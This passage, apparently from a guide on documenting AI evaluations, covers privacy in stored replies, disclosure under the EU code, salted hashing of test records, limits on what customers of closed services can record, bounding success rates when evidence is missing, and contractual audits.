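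Storing raw replies creates a privacy problem if they contain customers' details. Tests can avoid this by using invented customers. For samples of real conversations, the company can delete the text after scoring and keep the labels, but then it can't correct the scorer's mistakes later.

A full record may also reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a filter. Under the EU code, the AI Office therefore receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, while the public gets a summary, where one is needed, without sensitive commercial and security details. Developers must keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. A company outside the code can publish a hash of its complete record on the day of the test, so that an auditor who later sees the record can confirm that nobody has altered it. The company should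 add a long random string to the record before calculating the hash, since an outsider could otherwise guess short entries such as "BF16" and check each guess against the hash.

Customers of a closed service can't see the weights, the precision, the chips or the batches. They should enter "unknown" in those fields and not assume that the values stayed the same. They can still record the model name, the date and time, the region and any version identifier the service returns, and check its replies for changes over time. Their claim has to be narrower, and might cover the service sold under a given name during the first week of October, with a weekly check for signs of change afterwards.

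Missing evidence can also make the score uncertain. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that labels each run as a pass, a fail or unknown, depending on whether the stored evidence supports the result. With P passes and U unknowns among N runs, the success rate lies between P/N and (P + U)/N. Suppose the courier confirms 180 of 200 test bookings, reports that 8 failed and won't release its records for the other 12. The success rate in the test was then between 90% and 96%, before any allowance for chance, and counting the 12 as successes would give only the higher figure.

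Contracts can fill some of the remaining gaps. The company can ask its provider for notice before any change to the weights, precision or safeguards. If the provider won't reveal the settings, an independent auditor could inspect them in confidence and report only whether the tested and production configurations match. The company would then know whether its test results came from the system its customers use.
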